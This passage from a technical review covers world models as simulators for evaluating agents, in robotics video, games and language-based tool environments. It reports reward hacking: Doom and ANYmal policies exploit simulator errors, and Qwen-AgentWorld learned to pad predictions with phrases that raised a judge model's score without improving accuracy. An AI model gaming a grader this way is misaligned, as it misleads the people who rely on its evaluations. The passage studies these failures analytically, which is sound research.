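Calculating this exactly would take 2^n combinations. To reduce the work, Li and colleagues divide the run into two blocks, estimate each block's contribution, drop any block that contributes almost nothing, and divide the rest again. In one test, the model was the ordinary video game Pong, and reality was a version in which the screen sometimes went black. The blackouts reduced the agent's score from 21 to 15. The method traced the whole loss to two blackouts, one of which had happened more than 50 steps before the agent lost the point. For a run of 3,000 steps, it needed 156 rollouts, while a version that treated every step separately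 failed even with 5,000.

The method assumes that only a few errors matter and that they push the score in the same direction. Two opposite errors in one block could cancel out, and the method would drop both. It also has to continue the real environment from altered states, which Li and colleagues could do because their games let them save and restore states. So far they have tested it only on errors they inserted into simulators, and leave learned world models to future work.

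### Choosing and training policies inside the model

Using the model to choose among policies adds another bias. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and the evaluator estimates each one's value with independent random error. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. If each policy has a simulated success rate of 0.665 and she runs 100 rollouts of each, the standard error is 0.047, so the highest estimate will be about 0.07 too high. With a thousand equally good policies, it would be about 3.2 standard errors too high.

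She can remove this bias by re-evaluating the winner with new rollouts. But if the model overestimates some policies, new rollouts will repeat the error, and the winner is likely to be one of those policies. Training inside the model makes this worse, because the training algorithm searches many policies for the highest simulated score. In the database example, it would quickly find bulk writes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a planner giving high value to runs that could never succeed in reality.

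*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks in the wrong order:

J(π) > J(π′), but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable when the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all the policies correctly, or when every policy has the same value, either in the model or in reality.

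Such reversals may be tiny. Suppose the database agent makes two decisions. The first policy writes and then checks, and the second writes with probability 0.51 each time. The second policy's true success rate is higher, at 0.9006 against 0.9000, but the model with a risk of 0.05 predicts a higher rate for the first, at 0.9500 against 0.9497.

Reversals can be larger when planning looks further ahead. If the reward at every step is between 0 and 1 and the total variation error is δ, the paper's rule of thumb is that a reversal can be at most about H²δ, where H is the effective number of steps. With δ = 0.001, this limit is 0.1 out of a maximum total reward of 10 when H is 10, and 10 out of 100 when H is 100.

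The best-known early example of exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment. The agent had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their world model on 10,000 games of random play and then trained agents entirely inside it. They varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
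|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, so almost any behaviour earned a nearly perfect score. In the real game, the resulting agent did slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. In some early experiments, agents also found ways of moving that made fireballs disappear as they formed.

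More randomness made such tricks less reliable, and the agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the model. But Ha and Schmidhuber identified the best temperature by testing the agents in the real game. An evaluator with only the simulated scores would have chosen the agent trained at 0.10.

### Pessimism and ensembles

A pessimistic evaluation gives a policy less credit when it relies on predictions that the model has little evidence for. The usual way to find such predictions is to train an ensemble, which is a group of models with different random starting weights or different samples of the data. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. The evaluator subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward,

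r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u measures the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes two other approaches. A method called MOReL sends the policy to a state it can't leave whenever a transition is too uncertain, and robust methods calculate the policy's value under the worst model in a plausible set.

An ensemble would not catch the bulk-write error, because all five recorded attempts succeeded and every model in it would predict that bulk writes are safe. A worst-case calculation would catch it, because five successes in five attempts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a corruption risk of up to 45%. At that risk, ten bulk writes would all succeed only 0.25% of the time, far below the true 10.7%. Pessimism can therefore prevent unjustified high scores, but it also gives low scores to good policies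 that are unfamiliar.

Disagreement can also be a poor guide to the size of an error. Singh measured it in the published ANYmal model, whose five prediction heads share most of their network. At 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, so it was good at showing which predictions were worse. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, when about 68% should have. To cover 68%, the predicted spread would have to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single value of λ can correct for this.

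*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the penalty and tries to make long rollouts more accurate instead. It uses 100 models, where earlier work often used five, and normalises the values inside each network to limit how fast errors compound.

### Recent evidence of exploitation

Singh's ANYmal study also shows that a high simulated score can mislead. A policy trained in the published model had a simulated return of 2.07 and fell in 10% of runs in the physics simulation. Policies trained in three rebuilt models had higher returns, from 3.79 to 5.13, but fell in every run. The published model's developers report training it on 6 million steps. The rebuilt models had only about 8,000, and their policies moved into situations far from anything in that data.

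Policies can also exploit the penalty for disagreement. Singh trained a policy in a new five-headed model fitted to 6 million steps from the physics simulation. The penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each simulated run almost immediately, which cut runs from 228 steps to one.

Researchers who train robot policies in video models report similar problems. *WoVR* (2026) warns that policies can exploit errors that build up in closed-loop rollouts, and *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to the parts of a rollout with the most invented detail. Training can still help despite exploitation. Policies trained in *GroundedDream* succeeded on real robots 20 percentage points more often than the policies they started from.

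The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) considers deliberate exploitation the strictest test of a learned simulator. An evaluator can train a policy to score as highly as possible in the model, then check whether its runs make sense. Singh's results suggest an easier check. Singh briefly retrained the published model on data from the physics simulation, producing 18 versions. All 18 predicted the robot's movement more accurately one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced policies that could walk.

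Singh then ran a policy already known to walk inside each version. How well the policy followed commands in a version was a much better predictor than the eight-step error of whether that version produced walking policies. This was a secondary analysis, and all the versions came from one original model, so the result may not carry over to other simulators. But the check needs no new real runs if the evaluator has a policy whose real performance she knows.

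## Testing robots in generated video

Even a robot arm at a table is hard to reset, because somebody has to put the objects back after each trial and they never end up in exactly the same positions. The work is also slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of OpenVLA, a robot policy whose developers needed about 100 hours of human labour for 2,500 trials. Several research groups have therefore run policies in world models that generate video and compared the results with trials on real robots.

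### From a first frame to a score

The world model in these tests is an action-conditioned video model, which generates video from an image and a series of robot movements. A test starts with one real image from each of the robot's cameras. The policy receives these images and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl". It then outputs commanded poses, which specify where each gripper should be and how far open it should be at each moment of the next second or so.

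The video model generates what the cameras would record if the robot took the action chosen by its policy. The policy then chooses its next action based on the generated video, and this closed-loop rollout continues until the run ends. A person or a model that can interpret video then decides whether the robot completed the task.

Policies often use several cameras, so the generated views have to agree. If the overhead view showed the gripper holding a banana while the wrist view showed the gripper empty, the policy would be reacting to an impossible scene. Developers often avoid this by generating all the views together as tiles of one large image.

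Many policies also need the robot's joint positions. A simulator could return the positions the policy commanded, but a real arm doesn't always reach them, for example when something blocks it. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a model to predict the measured positions along with the video.

### Two measures of agreement

Suppose an evaluator tests three policies on a real robot and in generated video.

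| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 30% |

The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of numbers come to lying on a straight line. If R is the real rate, S is the simulated rate, and R̄ and S̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ_i (R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[ Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² · Σ_i (S_i − S̄)² ].

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no linear relationship, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Here it is 0.0533/√(0.0867 × 0.0467), or 0.84.

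The mean maximum rank violation measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the evaluator finds all the other policies that the simulation puts on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real gap among them. She then averages over the n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · 1[(S_i < S_j) ≠ (R_i < R_j)].

The last factor is 1 if the simulation puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. In the example, only B and C are in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.10. The largest violation is therefore 0 for A and 0.10 for both B and C, which gives an average of 0.067. Swapping the simulated scores of A and C would raise the average to 0.30.

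Neither measure tests whether the simulated success rates match the real ones. If three policies really succeed 80%, 50% and 40% of the time, simulated rates of 40%, 25% and 20% would give a perfect correlation and no rank violation. The rank violation also can't exceed the real gap between the best and worst policies, so when all the policies perform about equally well, it will be low even if the simulator ranks them wrongly.

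### The Veo study

In December 2025, Google DeepMind published a large test of this approach, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, further on robot recordings so that it would follow commanded poses. The resulting model generated four views of ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, from above, from the side and from each wrist.

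The researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They created 80 combinations of scene and instruction by moving the objects, changing the distracting items around them, and rewording, misspelling or translating the instructions. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers also ran the same 80 combinations on real robots. The study included more than 1,600 real trials, counting later tests in altered scenes.

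The simulation ranked the eight policies accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the simulated rates were too low, so they couldn't be used to judge whether any policy was reliable enough to deploy. The real success rates had a standard error of up to 5.6 percentage points if each policy made one real run per combination, so the real ranking of two similar policies could also be wrong.

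The researchers then tested scenes unlike those in the training data. They used an image editor to change the overhead picture, and a second version of Veo 2 generated the other three views to match. They made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. This method can compensate for gaps in the robot recordings, because a video model trained on a huge range of other footage may be able to generate a toy octopus even if no robot recording contains one.

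To check the predictions, the researchers built the edited scenes by hand and tested five of the policies in them. For the policy that had done best in the ordinary scenes, the simulation predicted that toys would affect it least, the cloth more and an unfamiliar object most. Results from the real trials largely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06 across the changed conditions. The simulated success rates were again too low. The correlation is also imprecise because it covers so few conditions. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.86 about one time in 14.

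Choromanski and colleagues compared the five policies under each kind of change and found strong agreement for backgrounds and toys. Unfamiliar objects were less informative because every policy did badly with them. The generated videos suggested a reason for the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, the best policy went for a familiar banana instead. The developers could not have learned from a success rate alone that they needed to work on following instructions rather than on grasping.

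The model had particular trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Such errors might explain some of the missing successes, since a policy can't complete a task if the object responds wrongly to touch. The researchers also used edited scenes to look for unsafe actions. They had not yet achieved consistent views over runs of a minute or more.

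### Closed-loop tests and recorded actions

The Veo study was closed-loop, but some later studies were open-loop. They gave the video model the recorded actions from a finished run and checked whether the generated video ended the same way.

Recorded actions may already carry information about the real outcome. Suppose a robot tries to pick up a cup and misses. The policy receives an image of the cup still on the table, so it reaches again. If the grasp had worked, the arm would have moved on towards the shelf. Someone who knew only the arm's movements could often guess whether the robot had the cup, and a video model could learn the same pattern. In a closed-loop test, the model has to predict the outcome of the grasp without this help. If it wrongly shows the cup in the gripper, the policy will carry on to the shelf, and that mistake will probably decide the result of the test.

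*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports a closed-loop test of 18 policies for a single robot arm, on tasks that included putting a carrot in a bowl, stacking blocks and folding a towel. The researchers trained the policies on demonstrations of varying number and quality, so some were much better than others. Each policy made 20 real runs and 50 simulated ones, and the correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.877. With only 20 real runs, a success rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would probably not have reached a correlation of 1.

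The ProWorld test was also closed-loop, with 200 real runs by three policies on four tasks. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.33 for Ctrl-World, a video world model from 2025, and 0.67 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano. Wang and colleagues had first trained ProWorld on recordings from the same robot and tasks, which may explain part of its lead. In a second closed-loop test, they compared two policies' results on six harder tasks with the real success rates published by RoboChallenge, a robot testing platform, and used 120 of its recordings. Most of these tasks needed more than 80 exchanges between the policy and the model.

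Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, used recorded actions to test their model, HF-WM. Each of six policies had already been run on the same 90 real trials. HF-WM generated a video from the first image and the actions of each run, and GPT-5 judged the videos. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The rank violation was 0.002, all of it from two policies that tied in the simulation but differed by one success in reality.

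*DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) also used recorded actions, but compared the generated videos with a physics simulator rather than a real robot. Four policies each attempted 60 scenarios in the simulator (240 episodes in total). The correlation with the simulator was 0.964 for DreamTrue and 0.860 for Ctrl-World. A physics simulator can start every policy from exactly the same position, but it has its own errors, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with a real robot.

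| Model | Actions | Policies | Reference runs | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Veo | Closed-loop | 8 | Over 1,600, real | 0.86 for one policy across changed conditions |
| PlayWorld | Closed-loop | 18 | 360, real | 0.88 across policies |
| ProWorld | Closed-loop | 3 | 200, real | 0.95 across 12 policy–task pairs |
| HF-WM | Recorded | 6 | 540, real | 0.98 across policies |
| DreamTrue | Recorded | 4 | 240, physics simulator | 0.96 across 24 combinations of policy, task and setting |

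These correlations don't show which model is best. HF-WM has the highest, but its test used recorded actions and only six policies. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.85 to nearly 1, which overlaps PlayWorld's interval of 0.70 to 0.95.

Correlations across policy–task pairs can also be high just because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose all the policies succeed about 90% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one. A model that predicted only which task was easier would have a correlation close to 1, even if its predictions didn't distinguish between the policies.

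Ctrl-World's correlation was 0.33 in the closed-loop ProWorld test and 0.86 in the DreamTrue test, which used recorded actions, so a developer's opinion of the model would depend heavily on which paper they had read. The use of recorded actions may not explain the whole gap, because the robots, tasks and preparation of the model may also have differed.

### Better pictures and better evaluations

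Singh's ANYmal models were more accurate over long rollouts when they had trained on their own predictions. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with video by training Ctrl-World further on its own rollouts. The model produced 16 continuations of the same generated history, and training favoured those closest to the real recording.

People preferred the new version's videos 80% of the time in a blind comparison. But the correlation between the model's evaluations and real results, for three policies on three tasks, rose only from 0.796 to 0.822, a small change for so few policies and tasks. The rank violation fell from 0.053 to 0.006, so the new version made less serious ranking mistakes. The paper's main text leaves the details of this test to an appendix, including the number of trials and whether the policies reacted to the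 generated frames.

In a much larger study, Ma and colleagues examined what makes a video model a good evaluator. Their benchmark has 2,989 real trajectories from eight tasks, about half from human operators and half from several versions of one robot policy. They joined 324,000 short segments, generated by models that teams had entered in a public competition, into full closed-loop episodes. The paper sometimes calls these segments rollouts, but each episode takes 20 to 30 of them, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes.

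People scored each episode from 0 to 3. A video with the right outcome but poor images scored 2, and a good-looking video with the wrong outcome scored 1. Ma and colleagues conclude that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run matters more than short-term realism. This agrees with the earlier finding that Self Forcing made a robot model's frames much more realistic without helping it rank action sequences.

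Changes to a video model that a viewer would never notice can also affect how well it works for evaluating robots. Most video models predict a compressed code for each frame, which a decoder turns back into an image. Developers usually train this code only to preserve the image. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, also trained it so that the next frame's code would be easy to predict, and let the decoder use an earlier frame to fill in details. With the same training budget, this raised the correlation between policy evaluations in generated video and real ones by up to 0.45.

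### Invented successes

A video model may show a robot succeeding when its actions would have failed on a real robot. For example, the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of a banana, but the banana still rises with it. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success" and found it to be the most common failure of models trained on human demonstrations.

The likely cause is that people who demonstrate a task for a robot nearly always succeed. In their recordings, when the gripper closes near an object and lifts, the object almost always comes up too. A model can predict these recordings well without learning that the fingers have to be on either side of the object. This is another coverage problem, since the data contain few examples of what happens after a near miss.

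PlayWorld tested this explanation by collecting data from a robot playing with objects, sometimes overnight, instead of using only human demonstrations. One model proposed tasks based on the scene and another attempted them, often clumsily, so the recordings included many missed grasps, slips and collisions.

Trained on six hours of either demonstrations or robot play, the video model was about equally accurate on successful runs, with image errors of 0.084 and 0.082 respectively. On missed grasps, the error was 0.080 with demonstrations and 0.066 with robot play. The extra variety in robot play therefore helped mainly with events that the demonstrations rarely showed. But variety alone wasn't enough. Recordings of people playing freely with the objects through the robot's controls produced the worst policy evaluations, perhaps because people's movements were too unlike the policies'.

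Tu and colleagues found a similar weakness in other models. They used a separate model to work out the robot's actions from each generated video, and compared them with the actions the video was supposed to show. For OSCAR, one of the strongest earlier models, the error was 0.445 on successful runs and 0.712 on failed ones. For HF-WM, it was 0.328 on successful runs and 0.336 on failed ones.

Invented successes raise the scores of bad policies most, because bad policies fail more often. Wang and colleagues fitted one line to ProWorld's results when its training included failure data and another to its results when it didn't. They made the failure data in a physics simulator by replaying successful runs with the hand slightly out of place, and it made up 10% of the final training mixture. The table gives the simulated success rates that the two lines predict.

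| Real success rate | Simulated, without failure data | Simulated, with failure data |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 26% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% |

A real difference of 80 percentage points between a poor policy and a good one shrinks in the simulation to 61 points without failure data and 66 with it. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, because simulated success rates can be consistently too high for weak policies and still lie on a straight line when plotted against the real rates. The error was also in the opposite direction from Veo's, which underestimated success, so an evaluator can't assume that generated video always errs in the same direction.

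DreamTrue and HF-WM learn about failure without any recordings of it. Both start with a recorded movement and alter it, for example by shifting where the hand ends up or reopening the gripper. Both call the altered movements counterfactual, but nobody knows exactly what would have followed from them. People can still recognise impossible results, such as a cup that stays in the air after the gripper lets go.

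For DreamTrue, people labelled such defects in tens of thousands of videos, and the researchers trained a model to detect them. They then trained the video model to produce videos with fewer detected defects. On 160 altered movements, the number of videos in which a majority of three human judges found a faulty interaction fell from 77 (48.12%) to 10 (6.25%). An earlier model, GE-Sim 2.0, had 12 such videos, so this kind of training may not be the only way to reach a similarly low number.

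In the policy test, 144 of the 240 episodes failed in the physics simulator. Ctrl-World showed 26 of these failures as successes, and DreamTrue showed 12. DreamTrue also showed 11 of the 96 successes as failures. These errors nearly cancelled, so its average success rate was only 0.4 percentage points too high even though it got 23 episodes wrong. The test didn't include DreamTrue without counterfactual training, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage over Ctrl-World came from that training.

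HF-WM's training used two rewards, one for following the altered actions and one for physical plausibility. With only the plausibility reward, the model tended to produce nearly motionless scenes or movements that contradicted the actions. With only the reward for following actions, the arm moved correctly but the objects often didn't. Using both reduced the error in recovered actions on failed runs from 0.376 to 0.336, while the error on successful runs barely changed.

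Tu and colleagues also found that when the written instruction describes the intended result, a video model may generate that result instead of what the actions would cause. They therefore gave HF-WM the same sentence for every robot video, "A robot performs a manipulation task." The world model doesn't need the real instruction, although the policy still does.

Even a well-trained defect detector can judge only from images. Li and colleagues warn that when the view is limited or blocked, their method may reward an interaction that looks right but is physically wrong. For instance, if the gripper hides the object at the moment of contact, a missed grasp and a successful one may look the same until the arm lifts.

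## Simulating software, tools and users with language models

A robot simulator has to generate video, but an agent that works on a computer mostly reads text, such as the output of a command, a tool's reply or a list of the buttons on a screen. A language world model predicts that text, so it can stand in for systems that an evaluator can't copy, such as another company's servers.

### Answering a command or a click

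The evaluator gives the model a description of the environment, everything the agent has seen and done so far, and the agent's new action. The model then writes what the environment would return:

ô_{t+1} ~ p_θ(· | d, h_t, a_t),

where d is the description, h_t the history and a_t the action. The agent reads the predicted reply and acts again, so this is a closed-loop rollout. ToolEmu, a safety test in which a language model plays the tools, and OpenAI's tool simulator both depend on predictions of this kind.

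Language models simulate clicks in the same way, with a text version of the screen. A click on a long web page may change only a few elements, so some models predict just the changes, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of these models by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026).

Predicting even a short reply can take a world model many steps of reasoning. In one example from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the agent requests data from a server on its own machine and passes the result to a program that formats it. Node.js, which the server needs, isn't installed, so the server never started, the request returns nothing, and the formatting program stops with a particular error message. The world model has to predict that message without running any of the software.

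A language model simulating a computer also has to keep track of changes that produce no output. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes report.txt. The terminal prints nothing, but if the agent tries to read the file twenty steps later, it should get a "missing file" error. A real computer returns this error because the file is no longer on the disk. A language model has only the history, which may still contain the file's text from an earlier step, so it could easily print that text again.

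One-step accuracy can be high in simple environments. Li and colleagues report about 99% for models trained on two text games, ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (school science experiments). But if each step had an independent 1% chance of error, only 74% of 30-step runs would be error-free.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

In June 2026, the Qwen team at Alibaba released two language world models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. They simulate seven kinds of environment: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The team trained them in three stages on more than 10 million recorded trajectories.

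In the first stage, the models learned to predict the environment's replies and also trained on specialist texts in subjects such as law and medicine. A simulator of a hospital's records system, for instance, needs some medical knowledge. In the second stage, they learned from 7,094 examples to reason before predicting. The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which another language model compared each prediction with the real reply and scored it. The models learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the score without making the prediction more accurate. The Qwen team countered this partly with automatic checks of correctness, which made up a tenth of the reward.

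The team also built a benchmark of 2,170 predictions from real runs by five agents. GPT-5.2 compared each predicted reply with the real one and rated its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The larger model averaged 58.71 out of 100, barely ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25, while the Qwen model it was built from averaged 54.74. Web search was the hardest area, with a best score of 37.82, because predicting search results requires knowledge of what is on the web. Each prediction started from the real history up to that point, so the scores don't measure how errors build up when a model has to continue from its own replies.

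Agents that trained inside the simulator improved on several tests. After an agent practised in 4,000 simulated environments, its score on Claw-Eval, a test of everyday digital tasks, rose from 65.4 to 69.7. On Tool Decathlon, which tests the use of 32 applications, training in ordinary simulation lowered the score slightly, from 32.4 to 31.5, but telling the simulator to add difficulties, such as intermittent errors and incomplete results, raised it to 36.1.

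These gains are evidence that the simulator is useful for training, but an evaluator needs it to give agents the scores they would get in reality. The two aims can conflict. In one experiment, the team had the simulator invent fictional worlds and return search results that withheld the full answer. An agent trained this way scored 50.3% on a real search test, while one trained with a live search engine scored 45.6%. Training on the simulated results raised the average number of pages the agent opened per task from 2.5 to 4.0, while training with the live search engine lowered it to 1.5, because the real results often contained enough information. A simulated search engine that withholds answers may be useful for training, but it would give too low a score to an agent that relies on short search results.

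### Correct replies and wrong states

The case of the deleted file is hard for a language model partly because the model must reconstruct the current state from the history. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) removed that difficulty by giving seven large models the complete current state, the agent's tool call and the tool's program code. The models had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored state. The 400 cases came from 167 small software systems, such as one for managing investment funds, and the correct answers came from running the code.

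| Changes to the state | Cases | Models' accuracy on the new state |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% |

Overall, the models got 33–42% of states right, while a program that always predicted no change would have got 25%. Accuracy recovered slightly in the last row because some of those cases repeat one simple change across many records. The test was strict, since one wrong field made the whole state wrong, and some fields contained clock times that no model could have known. The models also answered without extended reasoning and might do better with it.

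A wrong state is especially troublesome when the reply is right. In cases that required three or more changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50–64% of the time when they got the new state wrong. For example, a simulator might confirm the purchase of a fund without reducing the cash balance. The reply would give no sign of the error, and the agent's next purchase would succeed when it should have failed for lack of money.

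*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models, which had to work out the state from the history. In each of the 1,632 tasks, the model predicts the result of one action in code, business software, a game, a dialogue or a problem in mathematics or science. GPT-6 Astra got the most right (49.57%), followed by Grok 4.6 (28.13%). The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model got only 14.46%, below most of the general-purpose models. GLOBEBENCH marks each answer right or wrong, whereas Qwen's benchmark gives partial credit for a reply that looks right but contains a wrong value.

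The models averaged 43.49% when the action changed nothing, but 5.10% when it changed things beyond those it named. For example, deleting a customer might also cancel that customer's orders. Nearly all of the tasks in the second group were long artificial sequences in which the answer could depend on a much earlier event, so the low figure reflects demands on memory as well as indirect effects. The averages also count refusals by four Claude models as failures. Because the benchmark concentrates on difficult skills, a simulator would probably make fewer errors in ordinary use.

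A simulator can also reject an action that the real system would accept, for instance by applying a rule that the real system doesn't have. Saban and colleagues note that EnvSimBench's analysis includes such cases. In their own tests, models wrongly predicted an error for only 1.21% of actions that should have succeeded. At that rate, though, about 31% of 30-step runs would contain at least one false error. Invented rules tend to make an agent's score too low, while failing to keep track of changes can make it too high, as with the fund purchase.

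### Replaying simulated runs in the real environment

A replay test checks whether an agent that succeeds in the simulator would also have succeeded in reality. The evaluator records the agent's actions as it attempts a task in the simulator, then sets up the same task in the real environment, enters the recorded actions one by one and checks whether they complete it.

Long and colleagues used this test in October 2026 to compare two simulators of ALFWorld and SciWorld. One was a language model with an ordinary prompt. The other, their Trace2Env system, uses the same kind of model but first analyzes recorded runs of the real environment.

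| Game and simulator | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed | Agent's success in the real game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld, plain prompting | 97% | 3% | 93% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 88% | 85% | 93% |
| SciWorld, plain prompting | 92.5% | 45% | 85% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% | 85% |

With plain prompting, at least 94 of the 100 ALFWorld runs succeeded in the simulator but failed on replay. In one of them, the agent tried to set down a tissue box with a "put" command. ALFWorld has no such command (the right one is "move"), so nothing happens in the real game. The prompted model replied that the box was in place, and the agent continued as though it were. All the later replies were consistent with this, so nothing in the simulated run looked wrong.

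Trace2Env predicted that nothing would happen. The agent then checked what it was carrying, and the box was still on the list. The agent asked for help, saw the "move" command and finished the task.

Trace2Env built its ALFWorld simulator from 40 successful runs totaling 836 steps. A language model compiled these runs into what Long and colleagues call a worldbook, which lists the possible actions and the facts to track, keeps examples of real replies, and states general rules with references to the steps that support them. If an action worked in one run and failed in another, comparing the two could reveal a condition that the action requires.

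During a simulated run, Trace2Env stores the current state separately from the conversation. For each action, the model looks up relevant entries in the worldbook, then proposes a reply and a list of changes to the state. Ordinary software checks the changes against the rules and saves them if they pass. A deleted file therefore stays deleted without the model having to search a long history for the deletion. The system also separates general facts about the environment from facts about one run. For example, an old log may show how a terminal displays a file, but it isn't evidence that the same file exists in the current run.

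In seven other environments, Trace2Env's predictions of single replies scored an average of 75.94 out of 100, compared with 69.51 for plain prompting. Most of the improvement came from the worldbook, which raised the average to 74.35 when added to a plain prompt. The system for storing and checking the state reached only 70.79 without the worldbook. From these one-step scores alone, an evaluator would hardly expect the two simulators' replay rates to be as far apart as 3% and 85%.

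Despite its replay rates, plain prompting came fairly close to the agent's real success rate. Its ALFWorld figure of 97% was four points above the real 93%, and Trace2Env's was five points below. In the real game, the agent could see that "put" had no effect and try something else, whereas a replay fixes its actions in advance. But plain prompting would probably also have given a high score to an agent that kept typing "put" until it ran out of time. The comparison included only one agent, a capable one, so the close estimate is a poor reason to trust plain prompting with others.

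Replay can also be too strict. For example, the real game might put an apple in the fridge while the simulator puts it in a cupboard. The simulator might still be right about how often agents find apples, but a simulated run in which the agent takes the apple from the cupboard to the table would fail when replayed in the real game. A low replay rate is therefore a reason to check where the runs first diverge, and whether an invented rule, a forgotten change or a harmless difference in the starting layout caused it.

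The evidence from SciWorld is weaker because it comes from 40 tasks, so the 15-point difference in replay rates has a standard error of about 11 points. Replay also needs a real environment that the evaluator can reset. For a live service, she could run the test only on a separate copy or a similar system, and would have to assume that the simulator is about as accurate for the service itself.

### Estimating a new agent's value from another agent's logs

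Trace2Env simulates the environment with a large language model, but an evaluator with several hundred logged runs can instead train a small world model. Liu, Xiong and colleagues proposed one in June 2026 called ADWM (Autoregressive Diffusion World Model). It compresses each observation into 64 numbers and uses a diffusion model to generate the numbers for the next observation. An adapter turns these into input the new agent can read, and the agent writes its next action as text. Other networks predict the reward and when the run ends.

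The researchers trained ADWM on 256 to 744 runs and tested it on agents whose runs were not in the training data. The tasks were answering questions, shopping on a simulated website and playing the two text games. In five of the six settings, ADWM ranked five versions of the same agent, which took random actions in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of steps. In the sixth, it ranked ten versions drawn from two agents. The researchers compared ADWM's ranking with the real one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

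| Method | Mean correlation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---:|---:|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 to 0.97 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 to 0.82 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 to 0.40 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 to 0.21 |

Five versions are very few for a ranking, because a random order would have a correlation of at least 0.9 about one time in 24. The 95% intervals for ADWM ran from 0.11 to 1.00 in three of the settings with five versions, from 0.00 to 1.00 in another, and from −0.91 to 1.00 in one of the two ALFWorld settings.

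The test was also easy. An agent that acts more randomly usually does worse, so an evaluator could guess the order without any logs. In the five single-agent settings, always ranking the more random version lower would have given a mean correlation of over 0.9 and matched or beaten ADWM in every one. The version of fitted Q evaluation in the table was weak too. It assumed that the agent always picked the action with the highest estimated value, except when acting randomly, so it used no information about what the agent would really do.

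ADWM's estimates were much too high. In one ALFWorld setting, the real success rates of the five versions ranged from 0 to 0.25, but the estimates were all between 0.77 and 0.79. One possible reason is that ADWM was trained with each successful run counted five times, because successful runs were so rare.

### Should the agent influence the environment's reply?

ADWM has an unusual feature called policy guidance. When generating the environment's next reply, it favours replies after which the new agent would probably take the actions the model predicts. Liu and colleagues intend this to correct for the difference between the old agent and the new one.

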